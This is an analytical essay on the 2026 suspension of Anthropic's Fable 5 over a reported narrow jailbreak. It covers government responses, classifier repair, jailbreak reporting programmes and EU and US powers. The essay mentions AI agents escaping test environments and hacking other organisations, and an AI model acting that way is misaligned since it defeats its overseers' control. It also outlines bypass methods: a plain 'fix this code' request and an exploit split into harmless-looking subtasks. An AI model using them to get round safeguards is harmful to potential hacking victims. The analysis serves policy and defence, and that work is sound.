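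A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, but the official gave no results. The only finding from government testers about Fable 5's original safeguards comes through Anthropic, which reports that CAISI tested both the old and the repaired versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This makes it harder to argue that Fable 5 had been released with poor protection, but it doesn't show that the bypass was harmless, since a system can be strong overall and still have a serious hole.

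### Katie Moussouris's assessment

Moussouris knew what the report contained because Anthropic had shown it to her privately and asked for her opinion. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. She told The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison quotes, that Anthropic was not paying her.

She concluded that the researchers had got Fable 5 to do ordinary defensive work. Defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and she considers helping with this the most valuable thing an AI model can do for them. She added that turning the model's output into scripts for testing the patches took several manual steps. That affects how severe the bypass is, because a technique that needs a skilled person at each stage is less useful to a beginner.

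Axios reported that officials dismissed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", a label that doesn't address any of her technical points. A better reason for caution is that Anthropic chose her. The company could decide who saw the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had. No independent reader chosen by the government or Amazon has given a public account to compare with hers.

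Moussouris's factual description is more useful than her claim that this was not a bypass. Fable 5 had refused the direct request, and the researchers got what they wanted another way, which Anthropic itself calls a bypass. She argues more convincingly that nobody can remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique, but the company admits that it also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often.

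### The alleged refusal

The best-known version of the government's case is a second-hand account by David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar. On 13 June he posted on X what he said he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a bypass, the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, Amodei declined, and the government reluctantly imposed export controls. Sacks also accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) quotes the post.

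Unnamed senior White House officials gave a similar account, describing the controls as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The article also repeats a report that Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision. In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's initial position was that this was "not a real issue" and that it would do nothing.

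A source close to Anthropic denied in the same article that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. Amazon had also told Anthropic about the finding, and Anthropic had read what it believed was the report in question, but it couldn't be sure that officials had no other concerns.

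If the 90 minutes began at 1 p.m., they ended at 2:30 p.m. Fable 5 was still answering messages more than seven hours later, so Anthropic did not withdraw the models when the government asked. It is much less clear whether the company also refused to repair them. People at Anthropic argued on the calls that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same things. An official who thought the matter urgent could easily have heard that as a refusal, even if the company was willing to work on a fix.

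The two sides also disagree about what happened before the release. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable 5's deployment, and a person close to the company told Reuters the same. The source who spoke to Axios had earlier claimed only that the government didn't object. The president's executive order of 2 June created a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release, so it isn't obvious what form an approval would have taken. An administration official accused Anthropic of failing to honour that order. Even a clear approval would not have covered a fault that nobody had reported yet.

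### Suspicions about access from China

The bypass may not have been the government's only reason for acting. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the bypass, and that Anthropic blocks use of its products from inside China.

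According to the White House, the administration had already threatened Anthropic with export controls about two weeks before the order, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The source close to Anthropic told Axios that the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without any such threat. Press reports named the company as SK Telecom of South Korea, which denies any link with China.

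The order's scope somewhat supports the idea of a second motive. It covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, although the vetted partners who had Mythos 5 would have little need to bypass Fable 5's classifiers. Concern about who could access the models explains the restriction on Mythos 5 better than the bypass does, and it matches the risk Lutnick cited in his letter. A simpler possible explanation is that the two models share the same weights and the government's lawyers saw no reason to separate them.

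When a member of Congress asked Kessler in July about Jassy's warning, he would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which does such assessments for the Commerce Department. Without seeing that evaluation, people outside the government can't tell how much weight the government gave to Amazon's bypass and to suspicions about China.

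## Choosing a response, and why a narrow bypass can lead to suspension

According to David Sacks, the administration gave Anthropic a choice in June between fixing the bypass and withdrawing Fable 5. Developers and governments usually have more options. Which one makes sense depends mostly on how severe the bypass is, which may be unclear for the first few days.

### From a log entry to a suspension

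CNAS wants the US government to match its response to the risk. The government could patch the bypass, correct the safeguards more broadly, limit access to people with verified identities, or cut off public access. The table also lists smaller steps that a developer can take by itself. In the bookshop example, a customer has gotten the chatbot to write a crossword clue that gives away the murderer in one novel.

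| Response | In the bookshop | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the report | Note the trick and watch for it | It is enough if the output is harmless or easy to get elsewhere | The bypass still works |
| Patch the technique | Block crossword clues about that novel | It stops the known method and hardly affects other users | Variants may still work |
| Widen the safety margin | Block all word puzzles about novels | It also stops some variants that nobody has reported | More false positives |
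| Act on accounts | Ban customers who use the trick | It affects only people who seem to be misusing the model | They can open new accounts |
| Require verified identity | Discuss endings only with known teachers | Legitimate users keep the ability | It shuts out people who can't prove who they are |
| Withdraw a capability | Stop discussing crime novels | It works even if nobody understands the bypass | All users lose a whole subject |
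| Suspend the model | Switch the chatbot off | It stops every bypass, known or unknown | All users lose everything |

The order is rough, because a ban is harsh for one customer but affects far fewer people than a wider safety margin does. A developer can also combine responses, for example by patching a technique and closing the accounts that used it.

Taking action against accounts that use a bypass works best while few people know the technique. In June this would have achieved little, because the technique's known users were Amazon's own researchers. Anthropic could still search its stored traffic for anyone else who had tried it.

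OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is an example of limiting access by identity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to offer the model only to vetted partners at first. OpenAI gave the government the partners' names, called the limit short-term, and expected a broader release within weeks. Limiting access before a release is much less disruptive than limiting it afterwards, because nobody depends on the model yet.

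Withdrawing a capability would have been difficult in June. Anthropic had done it for biology by sending nearly all requests on the subject to a weaker model. But the technique that Amazon reported amounted to the words "Fix this code", according to Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor. If Anthropic had sent every request to fix code to Opus 4.8, programmers would have lost much of what they used Fable 5 for. Anthropic therefore had few options between a patch and a full suspension.

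Anthropic now plans to base its response to a jailbreak on its severity. For the most severe class, it promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. These plans don't cover what the company will do while the severity is still in doubt, which was the problem in June.

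CNAS suggests that governments can also help likely targets strengthen their defences if a bypass gives more people the means to attack computer systems. That takes longer than switching off a model, but it also helps against attackers who use other tools.

### Why officials may suspend a model over a narrow bypass

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities. The damage that failed safeguards can allow depends on what the model can do, and Anthropic itself says this model finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If every safeguard on Fable 5 had failed, anyone with an account could have used those abilities. Officials who heard of a narrow bypass therefore had reason to ask how much wider it might become.

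They could not find out quickly, because a report describes only what the finder tried, and someone else may get further with the same technique. Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government before it published its conclusions. There was also no agreed severity scale, so calling the bypass "narrow" could reassure only people who already trusted the company's judgement.

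The harm from an attack can also be harder to reverse than a suspension. The government can restore access to a model whenever it likes, but if criminals use a bypass to break into a hospital's network, nobody can undo the theft of the patients' records. Officials also have a personal reason to be cautious, since the public would blame them for an attack they had been warned about. The losses from a suspension are spread over many users, few of whom will lose enough to complain much. This may lead officials to suspend a model even when the users' total losses are greater than the expected harm from the bypass.

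The Commerce Department's letter made a moderate response harder because it imposed a licence requirement, which is a way to stop exports rather than to get a classifier repaired. Sources told Axios that the government's struggle to keep up with the technology, combined with personality clashes, had produced "a blunt instrument" when a more precise one was needed. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of trusted organisations from the controls on Mythos 5. He could presumably have included similar exemptions in the original letter, so its breadth was partly a choice.

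Trust was low before Amazon called. Tom's Hardware reported that in April outsiders had used information from a data breach to access the restricted Mythos model. Anthropic's past warnings probably didn't help either. Sacks complained that the company had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* quotes Amodei as saying in 2023 that "a jailbreak could be life or death". A company that has said such things will have trouble persuading officials that a particular jailbreak is harmless, even if it is right.

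### How the same report can support opposite decisions

Two people can read the same report, reason correctly and still disagree about what to do. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose 5% of new models have a serious hole in their safeguards that would give attackers broad access to dangerous abilities. If a model has such a hole, there is a 90% chance that somebody soon reports a narrow bypass. People also report narrow bypasses in models with sound safeguards, and the disagreement is about how often this happens.

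Of 1,000 models, 50 have a serious hole, and 45 of those produce a report. The other 950 are sound. If 60% of the sound models also produce a report, that adds 570 reports, and 45 of the 615 reports come from a model with a serious hole. If only 10% of the sound models do, that adds 95 reports, and 45 of the 140 come from a model with a serious hole.

| Sound models that yield a narrow bypass | Reports from models with a serious hole | Reports from sound models | Chance of a serious hole, given a report |
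|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45 | 570 | 7% |
| 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |

Given the same evidence, someone who expects narrow bypasses in almost any model would raise their estimate only from 5% to 7%, while someone who expects good safeguards to hold would raise it to 32%.

Anthropic's view is close to the first row, or beyond it, because the company says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. If people found one in every sound model, a report of one would be no cause for alarm. UK AISI has jailbroken every system it has tested, which suggests that the true figure is much nearer 60% than 10%. However, the relevant figure is how often people find a bypass within three days of release, which must be lower than how often they find one eventually.

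The result also depends on the starting estimate. An official who distrusts the developer might start from a 20% chance of a serious hole instead of 5%. The same report would then raise the estimate to 27% if sound models often yield narrow bypasses, and to 69% if they rarely do.

The number of separate reports also matters. According to Axios, at least five companies besides Amazon called officials about Fable 5. If all six had independently found different bypasses, the chance of a serious hole would rise from 5% to about 37%, even if any given tester would find a narrow bypass in 60% of sound models. If the other five were repeating what they had heard about Amazon's finding, the chance would be 7%, the same as after Amazon's report alone. Officials could have distinguished the two cases by asking each caller what they had tested, but whether they did is not public.

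### The cost of a suspension and the case for a short pause

To decide whether to suspend a model, officials also need to compare the cost of suspension with the expected harm of leaving the model available. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a suspension costs users $20 million a day, and that a serious hole does an average of $200 million of harm each day it stays open, beyond what attackers could do with other tools.

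The two readings of the report lead to opposite decisions. At a 7% chance of a serious hole, the expected harm is 0.07 × $200 million = $14 million a day, which is less than the $20 million a day that suspension costs. At 32%, the expected harm is $64 million a day, which is more than that cost. The two amounts are equal at a 10% chance.

Real costs are much harder to estimate. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Greenberg Traurig warned business customers that they might have to check their promises to clients, their data rules and their industry's regulations before switching to another model. The daily cost should also include the flaws that defenders fail to find during a suspension, since these are left for attackers to exploit.

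The harm depends on how many attackers know the technique. Amazon had not published its report, which limited that number. But a programmer might type "fix this code" without intending to bypass anything, so keeping the report private would not have protected the model for long.

Officials can also wait for more evidence before they decide. Suppose a repair takes 20 days, but two days of testing would show whether the bypass is serious. Officials could leave the model available during testing, then suspend it for the remaining 18 days only if the bypass is serious.

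| Response | Expected cost at a 7% chance | Expected cost at a 32% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model available for 20 days | $280 million | $1,280 million |
| Suspend it for 20 days | $400 million | $400 million |
| Test for two days with the model available, then decide | $53 million | $243 million |
| Pause the model for two days of testing, then decide | $65 million | $155 million |

Testing first costs far less than either 20-day option. At 7%, pausing the model during the tests costs $12 million more than leaving it available, but at 32% it saves $88 million. If officials don't know which figure is right, a short pause makes sense because it could save much more than it could add to the cost.

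The result depends on the tests being conclusive within two days and on the pause then ending. If a developer agrees to a pause with no end date, it may become a suspension. To prevent this, the two sides could settle in advance who will run the tests, which results would count as serious, and when access returns if the tests find nothing. Such a pause would allow time for the kind of government testing that CNAS proposes.

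A voluntary pause might have prevented the order of 12 June. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that "this would have never happened" if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the bypass or pause access. If that is true, Anthropic could have been offline for a few days instead of 19. But it had little information when it made the decision. According to its own source, the government gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat.

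### Why GPT-5.5 stayed on the market

UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April, after six hours of expert work, and the government put no export controls on that model. The breadth of a bypass therefore can't be the only reason the government responded more strongly to a narrow one.

Officials explained that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. This is reasonable in principle, since full access to a weaker model can be less dangerous than partial access to a stronger one. However, Anthropic reported that GPT-5.5 could match everything Amazon got from Fable 5. The explanation therefore applies only to what officials feared somebody might get from Fable 5 later.

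The circumstances were also different. UK AISI found its jailbreak in testing that OpenAI had arranged, and OpenAI then tried to repair its safeguards. In June, officials heard about the bypass from another company after the model was on sale, and came to believe that the developer would not act.

Some people suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found it unclear why the government had singled out the company, and noted speculation about a link to the Pentagon's earlier decision to label it a supply chain risk. Sacks denied any connection. But Rozenshtein quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrating the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

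The government's request to limit GPT-5.6 is evidence that a grudge was not the only reason for the order. Two weeks after the order, the government was also cautious about a more capable model from a different company. The request was a much milder measure, though, and it was possible because OpenAI had cooperated before the release.

### Would the same standard halt every release?

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic objected to the recall of a widely used model over a narrow potential jailbreak. The company said that if the government applied this standard to the whole industry, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

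The argument is sound if any narrow bypass justifies a recall. Testers have found bypasses in every leading model they have examined closely, so no model would qualify for release under that standard.

The government may not have been using that standard. Officials described a narrower one, which a model fails only if it is at least as capable as Mythos, a credible partner has reported a bypass, and the developer neither fixes it nor pauses access. Most models would pass. But nobody had published this standard before the order, so Anthropic could not have known what it had to do to comply.

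Anthropic's warning applies more to the most capable models than to the industry as a whole. An administration official told Axios that anything at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, so it could make sure the government's own systems were ready. One person familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". If the government keeps this threshold, more models will fall under such a regime as other developers catch up with Mythos.

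OpenAI and Anthropic still released stronger models in September 2026. This doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, because the government never applied the strict standard to those models.

### Does every hole in such a model need fixing?

Sacks argued that a bypass that makes a cyberweapon operable can hardly be minor. He also said the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the bypass. Demanding a patch was fair for the reported technique, since Anthropic trained a classifier to block it within about two weeks.

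Sacks judged the bypass by the abilities of the whole model, but those abilities only set an upper limit on the harm a bypass could do. A particular bypass may make much less of that harm possible. It may still be worth checking whether the same method would work on more dangerous requests, which is the best version of the officials' argument.

Developers could not meet a demand to fix every hole, and each fix can make the model less useful to defenders, as Moussouris argued about the June bypass. The Decoder concludes that officials should ask how severe a breach is and how fast countermeasures take effect. A workable rule might require the developer to investigate every credible report by a deadline and fix any bypass above an agreed severity grade.

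Such a rule would require officials to accept that some known bypasses will stay open. Companies routinely leave minor flaws in ordinary software unfixed for months, but this is harder to defend in public when a company has called its own product dangerous.

### The loss to defenders

*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (Axios, 2026) reports that the security experts' open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross had over 40 signatures by the evening of Sunday 14 June. A day later it had about 100. The signatories included the chief executive of the security company Sophos and a co-founder of Veracode, which tests software for flaws. According to *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026), they wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. They also warned that Chinese open-weight models were only months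 behind the best American ones, so attackers would soon have similar tools whatever the US government did.

These people defend networks for a living, so their judgement of what defenders need deserves weight. Many of them also run or work for companies that sell security products and would benefit from access to the best models.

The signatories say that losing Fable 5 hurts defenders, but also that Anthropic's models are not uniquely good at finding flaws. These claims are in some tension, because if the second is true, defenders could switch to other models and lose little. If Fable 5 was much better than the alternatives, losing it would hurt defenders more, but a bypass of it would also help attackers more.

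Both claims can be true if they concern different tasks. Other models could match the easy results in Amazon's report, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 might still be better on hard problems. But Fable 5's classifiers were already sending many security requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. The clearest loss was therefore to the vetted partners who used Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards. They had little to do with the bypass, and it was two weeks before the government allowed some of them to use the model again.

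Stamos, who organised the letter, also worried about the precedent. He told Axios that the government had established that "American models can't do defensive security research". If developers expect punishment when a model finds vulnerabilities, they may remove abilities that defenders rely on. Anthropic showed some sign of this at first, when its repaired classifier blocked more routine debugging. But by September, Fable 5.1 let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, so the effect on Anthropic's policy doesn't seem to have lasted.

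Kahn reports that Moussouris accepted that the technique was easy to use, but argued that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. This argument is convincing for the flaws in Amazon's report, because attackers gained nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. For harder flaws, the balance depends on how fast defenders can repair what the model finds, since an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

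### EU powers in December 2026

The European Commission has had an explicit power to restrict general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's published text of the AI Act, it may ask a developer to:

- comply with its duties under the Act
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to the whole EU
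- restrict, withdraw or recall the model

The Article uses the word "request", but in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) interprets this as a power to require these measures, backed by fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can also demand documents and evaluate a model directly, including its source code.

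The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these talks are not enough. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during a formal dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes withdrawal and recall as measures for serious cases.

A bypass like the one in June would probably not meet the condition for ordering a developer to reduce a risk, because flaws that Haiku 4.5 could exploit seem unlikely to pose a systemic risk to the EU. Article 93 doesn't repeat that condition for withdrawing a model, which is the Commission's harshest power. It requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", which leaves the Commission a good deal of discretion.

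The EU's main advantage over the US approach in June is that officials can ask for something less than a withdrawal. Its main weakness may be speed, because the unit that oversees the riskiest models might struggle to reproduce a complicated attack within two days. Christoph describes the unit as small and cites a recommendation to expand the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030.

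The Commission has not moved quickly in the first big test of its powers, which concerns AI agents that escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other organisations. It sent both companies requests for information in October. By 6 December it was still assessing their replies, though formal investigations might open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research. That objection would be weaker for a bypass of a model already on sale.

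### US powers in December 2026

The US government has no comparable power designed for AI models, but it could again impose export controls by letter, as it did in June. The Commerce Department lifted those controls before any court had ruled on them, so their legal basis is still uncertain.

Other existing powers are no better suited. Treasury sanctions apply to more kinds of dealings than export controls do, and those on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Harvard Law Review points out that the law behind these sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

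The Commerce Department could make its approach more predictable under existing rules. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control for every model that has them, using a temporary category for newly controlled items. Developers would then know in advance which models were affected. It would still be unclear whether remote access legally counts as an export.

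Congress could settle that question with the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed the bill in January and sent it to the Senate, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains how the two chambers' texts differ. The House version covers software that people use over the internet and could give the Commerce Department clear authority over access to US AI models, while the Senate version covers only rented computing infrastructure. Even the House version is about foreign access, so to take a model away from Americans, officials would still have to rely on the developer's inability to tell its users apart.

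The executive order of 2 June set up voluntary government reviews of new models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order states the framework is not a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement, and that in August the White House went over the framework with AI companies but declined to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A developer that hasn't seen the framework can't check its release against it, and outsiders can't tell whether the government treats all developers alike.

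Just Security warned in June that the government might be left with only more private, one-off orders unless it considered broader safety rules. Rozenshtein wants Congress to create a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. In an essay published days before the order, Amodei proposed basing such decisions on third-party assessments, with protection against political favouritism. Neither the export letter nor the voluntary framework lets officials order a developer to patch a bypass while the model keeps running.

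## Repairing the classifier and restoring access

Anthropic repaired the June bypass with a new classifier while Fable 5 was offline. In a repair, blocking a known technique is easier than blocking unreported variants without also blocking a lot of harmless work.

### From a report to a new classifier

A developer first has to reproduce the bypass. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one conversation isn't enough to tell whether a bypass works reliably or succeeded by chance. If a customer reports that the bookshop's chatbot revealed a murderer's identity in a crossword clue, the staff should send the same request 100 times and count how often it works.

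Next, they write variants of the trick that use other novels, other languages, or anagrams instead of crossword clues. They train the classifier on some of these and keep the rest for testing, because a classifier usually does well on examples it was trained on. They also add harmless requests that resemble the trick, such as a crossword about famous detectives, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block every crossword.

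Then they measure missed detections and false positives. These results are invented.

| Type of request | Blocked before the repair | Blocked after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The crossword trick as reported | 5% | 99% |
| The same trick with new novels and wordings | 5% | 80% |
| Anagrams and other word puzzles that give away the ending | 5% | 30% |
| Ordinary customers' harmless requests | 1% | 2% |

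If the shop published only the 99% figure, the repair would look almost complete. The false-positive rate has also risen by one percentage point, so a shop with 10,000 harmless requests a day would block 100 more of them.

Outside testers should attack the new classifier before release, because they will think of variants the staff missed. The developer can also run it on live traffic for a while without letting it block anything, as Anthropic did with an earlier design, to find out how many ordinary requests it would interrupt.

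### What the June repair achieved

Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In a very small share of cases, the model might still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The announcement doesn't give the number or variety of Anthropic's attempts. To be 95% confident that a classifier misses fewer than 1% of attempts, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts without a miss, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Anthropic could easily have made many more, but 10,000 attempts with nearly the same wording would reveal less about the repair than a few hundred varied ones.

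CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also tested the safeguards. Poireault (2026) called them "US-approved" in a subheading of *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, but the public evidence is weaker than the phrase suggests. Anthropic relayed CAISI's verdict of "extraordinarily strong" without any results. The verdict also covered both the old and the new safeguards, so it doesn't show how much the repair helped. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, which suggests that officials were satisfied, though they may also have had other reasons.

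Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't publish a rate. The increase is unsurprising because the technique amounted to asking the model to "fix this code". Programmers make that request all day, often about code that happens to contain a security flaw. Willison (2026), in *16th June 2026*, considers such flaws the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. A classifier that blocks the request at the first message has almost no information to distinguish a researcher probing the safeguards from someone trying to fix a broken website.

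Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which limits what the repair can achieve. By Anthropic's account, Opus 4.8 had matched Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report, so the repair did little or nothing to hinder an attacker looking for those flaws. It helps only if the technique would also have worked on harder flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find. Officials seem to have feared that it would, so the repair was a sensible precaution, but it also interrupted programmers' work.

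### What 99% means for someone who keeps trying

Even if a classifier blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). If the developer closes the account after three attempts, the chance is much lower:

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03, or 3%

| Share of attempts blocked | Chance of success in 3 attempts | Chance of success in 100 attempts |
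|---|---|---|
| 80% | 49% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 3% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 10% |

If a classifier blocks 99% of attempts, limiting an attacker to three attempts helps more than making the classifier ten times as good and allowing 100. The limit works only if the attacker can't easily open new accounts. With 34 accounts and three attempts on each, the chance of success is back to about 64%.

A strict limit on blocked requests would also catch honest users. Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of a programmer's requests, and the programmer sends 100 a day. Over five working days, the chance of at least three blocks is about 88%. A developer that banned people after three blocks would lose most such users within a couple of weeks. The developer needs better evidence of bad intent before banning someone, such as repeated rewording of the same refused request, and a person should probably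 review the account before closing it.

The attempts may not be independent, either. A 99% block rate could mean that every attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, or that one piece of code in 100 gets through every time. Anthropic's figure is consistent with both. In the second case, resending a blocked request is useless, but anyone who finds a version that works can keep using it and share it.

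If Anthropic is right that the answers that get past the classifier lack useful detail, the 63% is the chance of getting a fairly harmless answer.

### Why a patch may not stop the variants

The 99% figure applies to the technique that Amazon reported. Skilled attackers can often adapt, as UK AISI did each time OpenAI repaired GPT-5.6.

Some bypasses reveal no obvious flaw in the classifier to fix. According to Anthropic, one of the four exploits that Trajectory Labs obtained with help from Fable 5.1 was for Log4Shell. Fable 5.1 wrote some parts of the exploit as separate, harmless-looking programming tasks in new conversations, and ran the script that combined them. A weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal, but the policy allows the individual tasks. To stop this method, Anthropic would have to block ordinary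 programming or link the conversations afterwards.

A model can also have several unrelated bypasses. 0DIN, the bug-bounty programme, tested Claude models against its own catalogue of known jailbreaks and found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The June suspension cut the Fable 5 test short. The drop is encouraging, although 0DIN sells a scanner for such tests and a count doesn't show how much harm each jailbreak allows. A patch aimed at Amazon's technique would not necessarily have blocked any of the 11 that worked on Fable 5.

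Developers disagree with some researchers about how quickly they can fix whole families of bypasses. Google argues that fixes require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block an entire class of jailbreaks after training on a few examples. The speed of a fix probably depends on the bypass. A classifier can learn to recognise an unusual encoding or a fixed block of text, but a request such as "fix this code" looks like normal work.

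### How reports reach the developer

Amazon could contact Anthropic directly, but an independent researcher needs somewhere to report a bypass. Anthropic has an open, unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a website through which companies receive reports of security flaws. It also plans to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, since attackers could use a bypass at night or over a weekend.

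Anthropic also promised to notify US officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to give them the new safeguards to test independently. Before broadly releasing a model that substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, it will let government testers try the model and its safeguards. If this arrangement had existed in June, Anthropic might have told officials about the bypass, with evidence of its severity, before Amazon's chief executive mentioned it. The commitments are voluntary, and they don't settle who decides when Anthropic and the government disagree about how severe a bypass is.

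Most other developers offer less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability-reporting programmes, where they have them. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they found that a user can label a reply "Offensive/Unsafe" but can't describe the method that produced it, and gets no acknowledgement. This makes the buttons a poor way to report a technique that unlocks instructions for chemical weapons, though they may be adequate for reporting a rude answer.

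OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some bypasses related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers need the company's approval to take part and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page currently has a form for universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats, but the form doesn't cover narrow bypasses or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that researchers outside the paid programmes have nowhere safe to send a bypass related to these weapons is therefore too strong for Anthropic.

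Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the more open cyber programme to the pressure on Anthropic after the suspension. This is plausible, but more secrecy about weapons also has a safety reason, because someone could use a published jailbreak before every affected company has fixed it. Under their proposal, researchers would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers sooner.

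If researchers have no acceptable way to report a bypass, some will post it publicly or sell it. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. The tool gives researchers another way to report a bypass, but the developer still has to act on the report.

### Pliny's claims

Soon after Fable 5's launch in June, Pliny the Liberator, the pseudonym of the best-known person to publish jailbreaks, claimed to have bypassed its safeguards by using several AI agents together, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. The posted examples concerned hacking and chemistry. Anthropic replied that they didn't prove a real jailbreak of the model's core safeguards. The government acted after hearing about Amazon's report, although 0DIN blamed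 Pliny's post for the suspension.

In July, after Fable 5 had returned, Pliny announced a universal bypass but withheld the method. If the bypass worked, this protected the public from people who would have copied it. It also meant outsiders couldn't check the claim, which appears to be unconfirmed.

Anthropic's later statements leave the question open. On 30 June, it wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. On 1 September, it made a narrower denial, writing that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. Its example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that offers high uplift. A universal bypass that its finder keeps secret is not easy to discover, so Pliny's could be real without contradicting Anthropic.

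Pliny could have resolved this by showing the bypass privately to an independent tester, who could have confirmed that it worked without publishing the prompt.

### Fewer false positives in Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and says the new model's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. If "launch" means 9 June, before the repair, then Anthropic had more than reversed the increase in false positives that the repair caused.

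To test this, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's and Sonnet 5's. Real traffic is a better test than invented requests, but the result depends on how the language model decided which sessions were defensive, and people may bring harder problems to Fable 5.1 than they brought to the older models.

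Anthropic also says that it chose a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. In the Firefox test, the version without safeguards produced a working exploit in 98.0% of trials, up from 88.4% for Mythos 5. A classifier can have a wider margin and still produce fewer false positives. Anthropic now allows everyone to search source code for vulnerabilities, which moved the boundary of what it blocks, and a more accurate classifier can be more cautious while blocking fewer harmless requests. Anthropic doesn't make clear which model the margin is wider than, but it may mean Opus 5, whose safeguards trigger less often.

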